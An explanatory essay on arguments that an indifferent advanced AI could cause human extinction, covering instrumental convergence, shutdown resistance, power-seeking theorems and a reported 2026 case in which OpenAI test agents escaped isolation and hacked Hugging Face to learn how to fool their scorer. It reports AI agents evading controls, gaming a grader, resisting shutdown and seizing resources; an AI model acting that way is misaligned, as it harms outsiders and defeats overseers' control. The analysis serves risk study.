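# How an advanced AI could cause human extinction without hostility

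## The claim, its terms and its premises

Some researchers and philosophers argue that a highly capable artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction without wishing anyone harm. The system would be pursuing some goal of its own, and people would die because it used the land, energy or materials they need to live, changed conditions they depend on, such as a tolerable temperature, or eliminated them as an obstacle.

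The claim is that an advanced AI could cause human extinction in pursuit of its goal, without hating humans. The AI need not be conscious, because if it selects actions by how well they serve its goal, that is enough to explain what it does. In some versions of the claim, humans do not figure in the AI's plans at all. In others, the AI deliberately acts against humans because they might switch it off before it achieves its goal, but it would otherwise have no reason to oppose them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), which analyses the routes by which AI might end or cripple civilisation, makes the general point that catastrophic behaviour does not imply malevolent intention.

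### Terms

Advanced AI means an AI system, or a population of them, that outperforms humans at most tasks that matter for gaining and using power, including research, engineering, planning, persuasion and making money. Superintelligence is the better-known term, but writers usually define it by intellect alone. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute use it for a machine that exceeds every human at almost every mental task. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of the book, objects that intelligence is not the same as power. An AI could outperform people at the tasks that matter for power and still start with very few resources, so the definition of advanced AI leaves open whether it would win a conflict.

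In this debate, the word "goal" describes only how a system behaves. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 conference talk, Omohundro (2009) calls a system intelligent if it tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it, regardless of what the goal is or how the system works inside. Yudkowsky and Soares treat "wanting" in the same way. They describe the chess program Stockfish as wanting to win because it defends its pieces, lays traps and wins, without implying that it has feelings.

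Sienicki and Sienicki write the idea down formally. Call a rule for choosing actions a policy, π, and let U be a function that gives a value to each possible course of events. The worth of a policy is the value to expect from following it:

V(π) = E[U | π]

The system favours action a over action b when V(π_a) > V(π_b), where policy π_a starts with a, π_b starts with b, and both continue by the same rule. This definition does not involve anger or ambition. Human survival has "no weight" for a system if U takes the same value for any two courses of events that differ only in whether humans survive. Such a system might still protect people, but only where their survival helped bring about something else that increases U.

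A trained system's "goal" could mean the measure that developers used in training, the instruction that a user gives, or the objective that best describes how the system behaves in use. These can differ. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that training a system with reward does not establish that it maximises reward afterwards. The extinction argument is about the objective that describes behaviour. It also relies on a distinction between final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help it reach another goal.

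Alignment is the degree to which an AI's goals give weight to what humans want, and misalignment is a shortfall in it. An AI that cared about people very slightly would therefore be badly misaligned but not quite indifferent to them. Developers cannot check a system's alignment by looking inside it, because modern AI systems are "grown, not crafted", a phrase from Yudkowsky and Soares that Kraus discusses. A training process adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can tell from those numbers what the system will do in a new situation. Misuse differs from misalignment in that a person supplies the harmful aim and the AI carries it out. It could kill a great many people, but human intentions would explain the deaths, and the AI would not need goals of its own.

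### Extinction, collapse and disempowerment

Public debate about "the end of humanity" often runs together three outcomes that Sienicki and Sienicki take care to separate.

Extinction is the death of every living human. A catastrophe that killed billions but left one small community alive would not count as extinction, and a population that could no longer have children would not be extinct until its last member died.

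In an irreversible collapse, people survive but permanently lose the institutions, technology and organisation that a viable civilisation needs. A society that rebuilds after a severe collapse has recovered, even if rebuilding takes centuries and produces institutions unlike today's.

Permanent disempowerment is the lasting loss of human influence over the future. A large, healthy and prosperous population could suffer it. It might happen without a disaster, as people hand over one decision after another to automated systems until they have no realistic way of taking any of them back. Delegation alone is not disempowerment, because people often delegate decisions while keeping the ability to reverse them.

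These outcomes can overlap, but evidence for one is not enough to establish another. The term "existential risk" covers all three. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its standard meaning in *Existential Risks* (2002), where he applied it to threats that could cause human extinction or destroy the potential of intelligent life that began on Earth. Because extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, the probability of existential catastrophe sets only an upper limit on the probability of extinction. Someone who puts existential risk from AI at 20 per cent could consistently put the risk of extinction from AI at 19 per cent or at 1 per cent.

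### How the claim developed

The most famous version of the claim comes from Yudkowsky (2008), who wrote in a chapter for the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, "but you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". People who quote the line often leave out its setting. Yudkowsky was imagining an AI that already had molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things atom by atom, and that could rearrange the solar system with nobody able to oppose it. The line describes the AI's motive and assumes it has the power to act on it.

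In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) gave a general reason why AI systems with harmless goals might still cause harm. His example was a chess-playing robot. He argued that, unless its designers are very careful, the robot will resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and try to steal resources, because it can't play chess while it is off and extra resources help with almost any goal. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", by which he meant tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

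*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave this line of thought its standard form in two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, so a superb reasoner might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same instrumental goals, such as gaining resources. Orthogonality concerns which minds are possible and leaves open which ones developers are likely to build.

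Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) added a third idea, that the first superintelligence might gain a decisive lead over everyone else and be able to shape the future alone. Human bodies are made of useful matter, and people depend on much more matter to live. From these points, Bostrom concluded that the first superintelligence could have both the power and the reason to act in ways that cause human extinction.

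The worry reached a much wider public in May 2023. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement is evidence that many experts took AI extinction seriously, but it named no mechanism, so some of them may have been thinking of terrorists using AI rather than an AI indifferent to humans.

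Yudkowsky and Soares went much further in 2025, predicting that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Kraus found the case vivid but unproven, because it is uncertain how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, and what will happen in the years before such a system exists. By October 2026, Sienicki and Sienicki were defending a narrower position. They agree that an AI could cause extinction without malevolence, but argue that finding an incentive in an idealised model does not show that a trained system will act on it, let alone succeed. They also argue that every step between a local failure and a permanent outcome needs its own evidence.

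Sienicki and Sienicki judge in the same paper that many of the proposed scenarios depend on capabilities that nobody has yet demonstrated. It is still unclear how individual skills combine. A system may excel at mathematics or software engineering and have little influence beyond the setting in which people use it. Its influence depends on how long it can act without approval, with which tools and permissions, and how reliably, and high scores on reasoning tests do not establish any of that. But several moderate abilities may add up to effective action in the right arrangement, so the lack of one outstanding ability is not much reassurance. The argument is about a future kind of system that combines such abilities, and developers are working towards it. Kraus noted in December 2025 that businesses were already trying to build agents, meaning AI systems that pursue goals with some independence,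 and that some company executives planned explicitly for superintelligence.

### The five premises

Suppose that an advanced AI exists and is good at recognising which actions serve its goals. The argument then runs as follows.

1. The AI pursues goals in which human survival has no weight.
2. Using what humans live on, or removing humans, serves those goals better than leaving humans alone.
3. Humans cannot make this too costly for the AI.
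4. Neither a need for humans nor a slight concern for them gives the AI a reason to stop.
5. The harm reaches everyone.

Therefore the AI causes human extinction without wishing anyone harm.

Premise 1 is about the AI's motives. Read strictly, it rules out any concern for humans, which makes part of premise 4 look redundant. The overlap is deliberate, because an AI trained on human writing and human approval might end up caring about people a little. Premise 1 would then be only nearly true, and the argument would need the further claim that a little concern is not enough.

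Premise 2 depends on the AI's goals, but given those goals it depends mostly on physical facts about what the AI could do with the materials and energy that people rely on, and how good the alternatives are. The premise contains two different reasons, either of which would make it true. Both appear in Noema's *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, an interview in which Bostrom imagines an AI whose only goal is to make as many paper clips as possible. Such an AI would be better off without humans because they might switch it off, and also because their bodies contain a lot of atoms. If the AI is after materials, human deaths are a side effect that it neither aims at nor needs, whereas stopping people from switching it off is a means to its end.

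Premise 3 is about the relative power of humans and the AI. Writers usually illustrate it with the gorilla, a strong animal whose survival now depends on human decisions. The premise can hold even if humans are not helpless, as long as the most harm they could do to the AI is less than what it stands to gain.

Premise 4 combines a claim about whether the AI needs people with a claim about whether it cares about them even slightly. The first depends on physical and economic facts, such as whether machines could run the power stations in place of people, and the second on the AI's motives. Yudkowsky and Soares defend both parts in *Its Favorite Things*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem and that an AI is unlikely to care about people even a little.

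Premise 5 again depends mainly on physical facts: where people live, what they need to stay alive and how far a given kind of damage spreads. If some people survived the initial damage and the AI had to go after them, the premise would also depend on the AI's power.

Some arguments for AI risk are shorter because their conclusions are weaker. The research group AI Impacts includes one in its *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, last revised in June 2024. Its premises are that AI systems will have goals, that those goals will tend to be bad, and that the systems will have the power to achieve them against human will. It concludes that there is some chance of a future that goes against long-run human welfare. Permanent disempowerment would make that conclusion true, but extinction would not follow without something like premises 4 and 5.

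All five premises have to hold together, so the probability of the whole is a product:

P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3) × P(5 | 1, 2, 3, 4)

As an illustration, if each factor is 80 per cent, the product is about 33 per cent; if each is 95 per cent, it is about 77 per cent. The conditions after the bars matter a good deal, because an AI strong enough to withstand human resistance is also more likely to be able to reach everyone. Estimating the premises separately and multiplying the results will therefore probably give too low a figure.

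If only one premise were false, the outcome would also depend on which one it was. If it were premise 5, some people would survive, perhaps with little or no civilisation left. If the AI needed humans or cared about them a little, they might survive on its terms, which could still mean permanent disempowerment. If humans could make an attack not worthwhile for the AI, there would probably be a standoff or bargain for as long as they kept that ability.

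## Hostility, indifference and conflict of interest

Some critics dismiss the argument because they think a dangerous AI would have to be evil. The psychologist Steven Pinker objected in 2015 that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". Michael Shermer, the founding publisher of the magazine *Skeptic*, later wrote that belief in an evil superintelligence assumes traits such as vengefulness and competitiveness, which no programmer would bother to include. Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, quotes both men and replies that feelings are irrelevant. A bulldozer can wreck part of a city if someone wedges its throttle forward, and a heat-seeking missile needs no emotions to strike its target.

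Torres's bulldozer does not respond to what people do, so they can get out of its way. The missile changes course when the aircraft turns, so the pilot has to outmanoeuvre it even though it has no ill will. An AI that pursues goals would be more like the missile. Pinker's remark is true, but it is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis and so is no objection to the extinction argument.

### Four ways of causing harm

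Suppose that rabbits live in a farmer's field. The farmer could kill them in any of four ways:

- **As an end.** He enjoys killing rabbits, or wants them to suffer.
- **As a means.** The rabbits eat his crop, and he kills them to protect it.
- **As a foreseen side effect.** He ploughs the field, knowing that the plough will crush their burrows.
- **By unforeseen accident.** He ploughs the field without knowing that there are burrows in it.

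Suppose one farmer kills rabbits because he enjoys it, a second kills them to protect his crop, and a third kills them by ploughing over their burrows. Only the first is hostile to the rabbits. The second has a conflict of interest with them, and the third is indifferent. If the rabbits all left the night before, the first farmer would be disappointed and might go looking for them, the second would be pleased that his crop was safe without any effort, and the third would not care. The farmer's motive therefore matters much more to rabbits that can leave, since any of the three would kill those that stayed.

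Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by the AI risk researcher Ryan Greenblatt, describes three possible causes of death after an AI takeover. The AIs might kill people to take or keep power, destroy the conditions people need as a side effect of industrial expansion, or actively want to kill people. Assuming that misaligned AIs do take over, Greenblatt guesses that the chance of extinction is about 15 per cent from industrial expansion, 5 per cent from the takeover itself and 4 per cent from an active wish to kill. He calls the notes "low-effort" and the topic very speculative, so the figures are little more than one researcher's ranking of the causes.

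Accident needs more care, because it depends on whose intentions are in question. Sienicki and Sienicki call a catastrophe accidental if the developers and users did not intend it, even if the AI carried out its task perfectly. Let G_S be the score that developers tell a system to maximise, and let Π_H be the set of policies that they would find acceptable. The specification is defective if

argmax G_S(π) ⊄ Π_H

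which means that at least one of the highest-scoring policies is unacceptable. It isn't enough that the score differs from what people really value, because two measures can give different numbers and still rank every policy in the same order. Nor does a defect show that the system will choose the unacceptable policy. If it does, however, the result is an accident for the developers and may be a deliberate plan for the AI. The four ways of causing harm classify what the AI does. An advanced AI would presumably foresee most of the large effects of its actions, so few of the deaths it caused would be accidents in the farmer's sense.

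The best-known illustration of harm as a side effect comes from the physicist Stephen Hawking. In a 2015 Reddit answer, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*, he wrote that the real risk with AI "isn't malice but competence". He gave the example of someone in charge of a hydroelectric project whose reservoir will cover an anthill. That person probably doesn't step on ants out of malice, but will flood the anthill anyway. Hawking repeated the passage almost word for word in his last book, as quoted in the World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (2018).

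In a later retelling, Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half*, the engineers whose dam floods an anthill "don't care or even notice". These failings have different remedies. Engineers who haven't noticed the anthill may move the dam if somebody points it out, but more information won't help the ants if the engineers already know and flood the valley anyway. The extinction argument needs engineers who know, since an advanced AI would hardly overlook eight billion people. The example shows that indifference is enough to kill whatever lives in the valley, but not that it is enough to kill every ant, because the dam drowns one colony and leaves ants elsewhere unharmed.

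### Two senses of "adversary"

People who say that an AI would be humanity's adversary could mean that it would be an ill-wisher, which wants people to come to harm, or an opponent, whose plans people must defeat to get what they need. A neighbour who hates you but never acts on it is an ill-wisher but not an opponent.

In chess, by contrast, the conflict of interest is complete, because one player can win only if the other does not. Your opponent sets traps, anticipates your replies and exploits your mistakes, but may also be your closest friend. This conflict is harmless because the rules confine it to the board. No such rules confine Omohundro's chess robot, which resists being turned off. While the robot is only playing chess, nobody has to defeat its plans to live as they please. It becomes an opponent off the board when somebody tries to switch it off.

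A little arithmetic makes the condition clearer. Let p be the AI's estimate of the probability that people will stop it if it leaves them alone, L the value it would lose if they did, and c the cost of preventing them. If prevention is certain to work, it is worthwhile when

pL > c

The inequality does not include hatred. If p is zero, the AI has no reason to act against people, at least on this account, but if p is one in a thousand, it has a reason to give up as much as a thousandth of L to make sure they can't interfere. Because p reflects what the AI expects people to do, an AI that expected resistance could act against people who had not yet resisted and did not know there was a conflict.

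L may also be zero. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that continued operation is not always useful to a system, because its task may be complete, another system may be able to take over, or its objective may favour accepting an authorised shutdown.

The conflict between the engineers and the ants is more one-sided. For the ants, the engineers are opponents as soon as they plan the dam, because the anthill will survive only if the plan fails or changes. The engineers make no plans about the ants, because ants can't stop a dam. If these ants could undermine the wall, the engineers would plan to get rid of them.

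Pest control suggests that deliberate killing need not involve hostility. A pest controller may like rats and still study where they feed, predict how they will react to a trap and kill as many as possible. The building's owner needs the rats gone, and killing them is usually the cheapest way to do it. If blocking the holes were cheaper and worked as well, the rats would live. The controller has no reason to follow them into the woods, but may well aim to kill every rat in the building.

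Settlers who want land but bear its inhabitants no malice are harder to classify because their behaviour changes. They first clear a forest where the inhabitants hunt, and the resulting hunger is a side effect. When the inhabitants burn the settlers' fences, the settlers start killing them to protect the farms. The deaths are now a means to the settlers' goal, which has not changed. Human settlers would probably also come to hate the people they were fighting, and might go on hating them after the land dispute ended. An AI would not have to develop that hatred, since it could recognise an obstacle and remove it without becoming angry.

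*John Clark Levin's Shortform* argues that a conflict with AI would follow the settlers' path. Replying to Greenblatt, Levin doubts that billions of people would die passively as a by-product of industrial expansion. People who saw that the oceans were about to boil away would fight back desperately, and either they would defeat the AI early or it would exterminate them to eliminate the threat.

That conclusion assumes that human resistance would threaten the AI enough to be worth eliminating. A commenter on Nate Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?* thinks this is plausible for a fairly weak AI, since killing most people might be its easiest way to win a conflict. A very powerful AI could use less than a trillionth of its resources to reduce the chance of serious human interference to less than one in a billion. If both writers are right about the cases they have in mind, killing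 as a means is most likely when an AI is strong enough to fight humanity but too weak to ignore it.

### What changes when hostility is absent

Human conflicts usually give some warning, because people who hate others tend to say so, make threats and recall past wrongs. An indifferent AI might do none of this. People make threats to get the other side to do something, and an AI that needed nothing from people would have no reason to make any. Anyone monitoring it for malice could find nothing while it acquired the means to do great harm. Its actions, and the access and resources it tries to get, would be better evidence of danger.

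Some familiar ways of ending a conflict would also fail with an AI that was not hostile. It would have no grievance, so an apology or a concession over a past injustice would achieve nothing, and it would have no malice to appease. People might still bargain with it over resources or control if they could offer something it could not simply take.

In other respects an indifferent AI would be easier to deal with. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* treats takeover as something a rational AI would attempt only if its overall incentives favoured it. Those incentives include how the AI regards the outcome it expects and, separately, how it regards the actions needed to get there. An indifferent AI might therefore drop a harmful plan if another plan served its goal as well, or if its training had made it reluctant to use the methods required. A hostile AI would value a harmless alternative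 less, because the harm would be part of what it wanted.

An indifferent AI would also have no motive to hunt down people who were not in its way. Unlike a hostile AI, it would have no reason to search for the last survivors on a remote island unless it wanted the island or feared what they might do. They could still die if it changed the climate or the air. This is one reason to take seriously the view of researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, that an AI would have to aim at extinction to cause it. It could do so without hatred, just as a pest controller can exterminate insects without hating them.

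This argument assumes that an AI would not be hostile, but it cannot guarantee that, and a hostile AI would be an additional route to extinction. Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research include the possibility that AIs end up with preferences about humans in particular, because humans are so prominent in their training. He thinks an active wish to kill is unlikely, since an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific. Levin is more worried. He writes that when current AIs defy people, it is usually because they have lapsed into playing a character, or persona, that is hallucinatory, psychotic or consciously malicious. The commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* observes that if killing or sparing humanity took a powerful AI almost no resources, even a very slight wish for people to die might decide the matter.

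### The break-in at Hugging Face

One recent case does not fit Levin's generalisation. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It intended to keep the agents, separate running copies of the models, off the internet and mostly isolated from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents, without any human telling them to, got round these controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They obtained a limited amount of private data and credentials that gave them further access.

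The first accounts already suggested no malice. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who had helped write the company's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI had also said that its models were only trying to solve the evaluation problem. At that stage, the agents seemed to have been looking for the answers to their test.

In August METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a more detailed account of the motive, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). It found that about 1,200 agents had been communicating with one another and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. The agents had found a way to produce the answers, but they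 wrongly believed that the scorer would also check whether they had obtained them properly, and they wanted to know how to fool it.

The investigators also had an AI system label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour, allowing several reasons for each. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 were interested in solutions or other agents' earlier attempts, and 21 wanted to help fellow agents or the group. The listed reasons do not include a wish to harm Hugging Face. The investigators did not have time to check the labels closely, and OpenAI puts more weight than they do on the search for solutions. By either account, the agents wanted a passing score, and they gained nothing because OpenAI's scorer did not run the check they were worried about.

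In terms of the four ways of causing harm, the break-in was a means, and the trouble it caused Hugging Face was a side effect. It was hardly an accident, since many agents noted in their written reasoning that the company was outside the scope of their task. One agent refused to take part. Another continued the attack but avoided deleting or rebooting Hugging Face's machines, on ethical grounds. The agents are therefore not a clear example of indifference. Wijk and colleagues conclude that such concerns were sometimes present but rarely changed what the agents did, and they quote one agent's reasons for continuing as "task impossible, peers doing it".

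The agents also opposed Hugging Face without wishing it harm. They worked to get past its automated security checks, mostly when a check blocked their next step. By the time the company locked them out, most had already stopped running. Of the remaining agents that the investigators quote, one decided to wait for access to return and another told the rest that a credential no longer worked. Other agents turned back to OpenAI's own systems.

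Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. These signs were in the models' behaviour, so a search for hostile intentions would probably have missed them.

The agents showed no evident malice, but the evidence about their motives is too limited to rule it out. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to examine only a short period, essentially the week from 7 to 13 July. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out part of what drives its behaviour.

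The case is good evidence that AI agents can knowingly harm outsiders for something as minor as a test score, but weak evidence about extinction. Nobody died, and deaths would not have helped the agents achieve their apparent goal. The agents were running on computers that humans owned and could switch off, and they were interested in Hugging Face only because they thought it might help with the test. The episode doesn't show whether killing humans would ever help an AI achieve its goals, or whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried.

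Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, finds the incident alarming. She writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that, compared with the cheating that AI systems were known for six months earlier, it feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover, because of the number of agents, their cooperation and the ambition of their plans. She expects that within another six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, and thinks it could grow to control the company and, later, much more. This is a personal judgement about a trend's direction, and it concerns takeover, which people might survive. Greenblatt, who investigated the same incident, had earlier guessed in his notes for Redwood Research that a takeover by misaligned AIs would lead to extinction about a quarter of the time.

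## Why an indifferent agent would want what humans need

The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so to get a passing score. The instrumental convergence thesis rests on the idea that a few things are useful for almost any goal. If land, energy and raw materials are among them, an advanced AI could have a reason to take what people need to live, even if its goal has nothing to do with people.

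### From drives to a thesis

Whatever an agent's goal is, the agent will usually achieve more of it if it continues to exist, keeps the same goal, reasons well, and has good technology and plenty of matter and energy. Bostrom listed these five instrumental goals in 2012. Omohundro had earlier reached a similar list by arguing that AI systems able to improve themselves would come to behave roughly like the rational agents of economic theory, which would lead them to acquire resources and use them efficiently.

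Bostrom argues that an AI would have reason to gather more than a modest supply of resources, even without the desire for status that partly drives people to accumulate wealth. With mature technology, it could turn matter and energy into more computers, backup systems or defences, which would serve almost any goal. It would need to launch only one self-copying probe to go on gathering resources. Expansion may not be worthwhile, he says, for an agent that lacks such technology or whose equally powerful rivals have already taken the available resources.

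Bostrom's definition of the instrumental convergence thesis starts from the claim that certain things would make a wide range of goals more likely to be achieved, and infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Most of the philosophical objections are to that inference.

### An agent that is indifferent to one region

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned the argument into a mathematical model. They divide the universe into n regions. At each step the agent shares out its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each one. Actions can use up resources or produce new ones, which the agent can then spend anywhere. If s_i is the final state of region i, the value of the outcome to the agent is

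U(s) = U_1(s_1) + U_2(s_2) + … + U_n(s_n)

and the agent follows whichever feasible plan gives the highest total. It is indifferent to region i if U_i is the same whatever happens there. Such a region adds nothing to the total directly, but its resources can raise the total by improving other regions.

Suppose there are just two regions: F, which contains a factory, and H, where humans live. The agent values only paper clips in F, and can turn one unit of energy into one paper clip. It starts with 200 units. H holds another 100, which cost 20 to extract. If the agent leaves H alone, it makes 200 paper clips. If it uses H, it makes

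200 − 20 + 100 = 280

so it uses H. What happens to the people there does not enter into the sum. If extraction cost 120 units, perhaps because the inhabitants fought back, the agent would end up with only 180 paper clips and would leave H alone, though not for the inhabitants' sake. At a cost of exactly 100 the two plans would tie, and its goal would give it no reason to prefer either.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove three general results. If extracting resources from a region returns at least as much as it uses, and uses only resources that the agent's best plan leaves idle, then some optimal plan includes it. If the extracted resources also let the agent achieve a better result elsewhere than it otherwise could, every optimal plan takes something from the region. The third theorem extends this to an agent that cares a little about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is greater than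 the most it could lose there by its own standards. In the example the gain is 80 paper clips, so the agent would still take resources from H if its concern for H were worth 79 paper clips, but not if it were worth 81.

Taking "something" from a region need not hurt anyone, since a small mine in a desert would satisfy the theorem. A toy model called the Bit Universe gives a stronger result. Each region is a row of bits, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can burn a bit to gain a unit of energy, or use a unit to flip a bit from 0 to 1. If the regions it cares about start with at least as many 0s as one region has bits, every optimal plan burns all the bits, or all but one, in the region it is indifferent to. The agent strips that region because it has so many uses for the energy. With only a few 0s to flip, it could leave most of the region intact.

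Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that a richer source of energy elsewhere would not be enough to make a powerful AI leave the Earth alone. They are answering the common objection that such an AI would not bother with us because space contains far more energy. If an asteroid offered the agent 10,000 units, it would still make 80 more paper clips by using H as well. It would leave H alone only if working there got in the way of something better, for instance because it had a single mining fleet and no time to build a second. Benson-Tilsen and Soares note how much energy the Earth's living surface holds, and think it implausible that taking it would use more resources than it yields.

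The model leaves a lot out, as the paper acknowledges. The agent knows everything it needs to know and finds the best plan without effort, which no real system could do. It also stands outside the universe it acts on, so the model represents the agent's destruction only awkwardly. People appear as part of the state of a region, and their resistance matters only if somebody adds it to the costs. Only the last state has value, so the agent loses nothing by waiting. The mathematics is simple, and the paper says that its theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. The model is still useful because it makes explicit that an indifferent agent leaves people alone only when using their region would not improve its best plan.

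### What the theorems about optimal policies prove

A second line of formal work counts how many possible goals favor each action. Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room where it can settle in place A or place B. The rewards 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. Shutting down is best in two of them and entering the room is best in the other four, because two of the three outcomes are in the room.

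*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), which Alexander Turner and colleagues published in its final form in 2021, generalises this count. The setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, actions that lead from one state to another, a reward for each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

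Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the greatest discounted reward the agent could collect starting from s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. Power in this sense is the ability to achieve a range of goals.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) gives a simplified version of the two main theorems. If the futures available from one state include a relabelled copy of all the futures available from another, the first state has at least as much power as the second for most reward functions. Moving to the first state also tends to be optimal, provided no other action leads to the same places. "Most" here means that if you swap the rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many arrangements favour the state with more options as favour the other one. Shutdown is usually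 a single state with no way out, so for most reward functions the optimal policy avoids it.

Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that when γ is close to 1, so that the agent cares almost as much about the distant future as about the present, optimal policies will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Their theorems concern optimal policies, which training rarely finds, so they do not show what a trained system will do. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) cites later theorems that narrow this gap by covering some sub-optimal policies and some agents that learn goals of their own. A larger gap remains because the proofs count reward functions without showing which ones developers will choose or which goals training will produce.

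Thorstad illustrates this with an example he calls Dreamland, in which the single shutdown state is replaced by a huge network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. Dreamland offers more options than anywhere else, so by the same theorem most reward functions favour going there. If that is a good prediction of what AI systems would do, developers could easily avoid the danger by offering every AI a Dreamland. If it is a bad prediction, because a sensible agent would see counting sheep as much the same as being off, then the number of states was never a good guide to behaviour. I know of no way to resolve this dilemma and still predict behaviour by counting states. The theorems do still show that an agent doesn't need a peculiar goal for options to be useful to it.

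### Extinction-level Goodhart's Law

Goodhart's Law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) formulates an extreme variant, Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, which is the hypothesis that virtually any goal specification, pursued to the extreme, will result in human extinction. The paper discusses a weak version that concerns only the limit of arbitrarily powerful optimisation. This version does not imply that any real system will reach that limit, or specify how much optimisation would be enough to cause extinction.

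One argument that an indifferent agent would endanger people has four steps. First, attempts to specify what people value will be imperfect, because notions such as "happy" and "alive" are hard to define in physical terms. Second, an imperfect goal gives the agent a reason to disrupt its surroundings, since it can use almost anything as a resource. Third, enough disruption kills people, who depend on their bodies and environment. Fourth, restrictions on what the agent may do will fail if it is powerful enough. For example, a robot ordered to stay inside a chalk circle could persuade somebody to act for it, upload a copy of itself to a nearby computer or rub out the chalk.

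Kovarik and colleagues take no position on whether the law is true, but ask what a model would need to test the argument. The model could not have "human" and "harm" as basic ingredients, because a game with one button for helping and another for harming would be uninformative. It would need an agent that can dismantle almost anything, an outcome that represents extinction, and at least one realistic way around restrictions. For a rigorous proof, it would also need near-optimal strategies that experts can work out. The real world has all of these features except the last. The Bit Universe is easy to solve, but it cannot test the fourth step because nobody in it reacts to the agent and the agent has no restrictions to get around.

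Experiments face a different difficulty, because they may require building the powerful AI whose danger is in question. The paper therefore suggests that current scientific methods might be unable to detect the risk of extinction from AI, though smaller parts of the problem may be easier to study. If this is right, the lack of a convincing demonstration is only weak evidence against the law, and no evidence for it.

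### Goals that can be satisfied

The law covers "virtually any" goal, which allows for exceptions. A goal is insatiable if more resources always serve it better, as with making as many paper clips as possible, and satiable if it can be fully achieved. Bostrom argues that even a goal that sounds satiable, such as making exactly 32 paper clips, might keep an agent working forever if the agent maximises its chance of success. After making the paper clips, it could count them again, then build better equipment and check once more. Each check would help less than the one before, but the agent would still prefer a tiny gain to none if checking used up nothing it values.

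A small penalty for each check is enough to stop an agent from rechecking its count indefinitely. Suppose the chance of a miscount is one in a thousand, each check cuts the remaining chance by 90%, and success scores 1. The first check adds 0.0009 to the expected score, the second 0.00009 and the third 0.000009. If every check also subtracts 0.00005, the agent makes two and stops. But the penalty has to matter to the agent's goal, and using energy subtracts nothing if the agent has no other use for it.

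Another approach is to build an agent that accepts any plan whose expected value is above some threshold, so it doesn't need to pursue small further gains. Such an agent has less reason to do something catastrophic, but it doesn't necessarily have a reason to avoid it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares warn that the approach may not be safe, because building a second, powerful AI to do the job could also meet the threshold.

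A deadline makes an AI less dangerous when the harmful plan is slow. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines an AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or taking people apart for their atoms would only delay the milk. Likewise, the agent in the two-region example would leave H alone if extracting energy from H took ten years and only paper clips made in the first five counted. Urgency can also make an AI more dangerous. Thorstad quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of an AI that is asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives every living person tumours within weeks, because that is the fastest way to run the trials.

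Bostrom finds no date after which expansion must stop being worthwhile for an agent that discounts the future. Such an agent cares less about resources it will gain in a million years, but it also cares less about what it will spend to get them.

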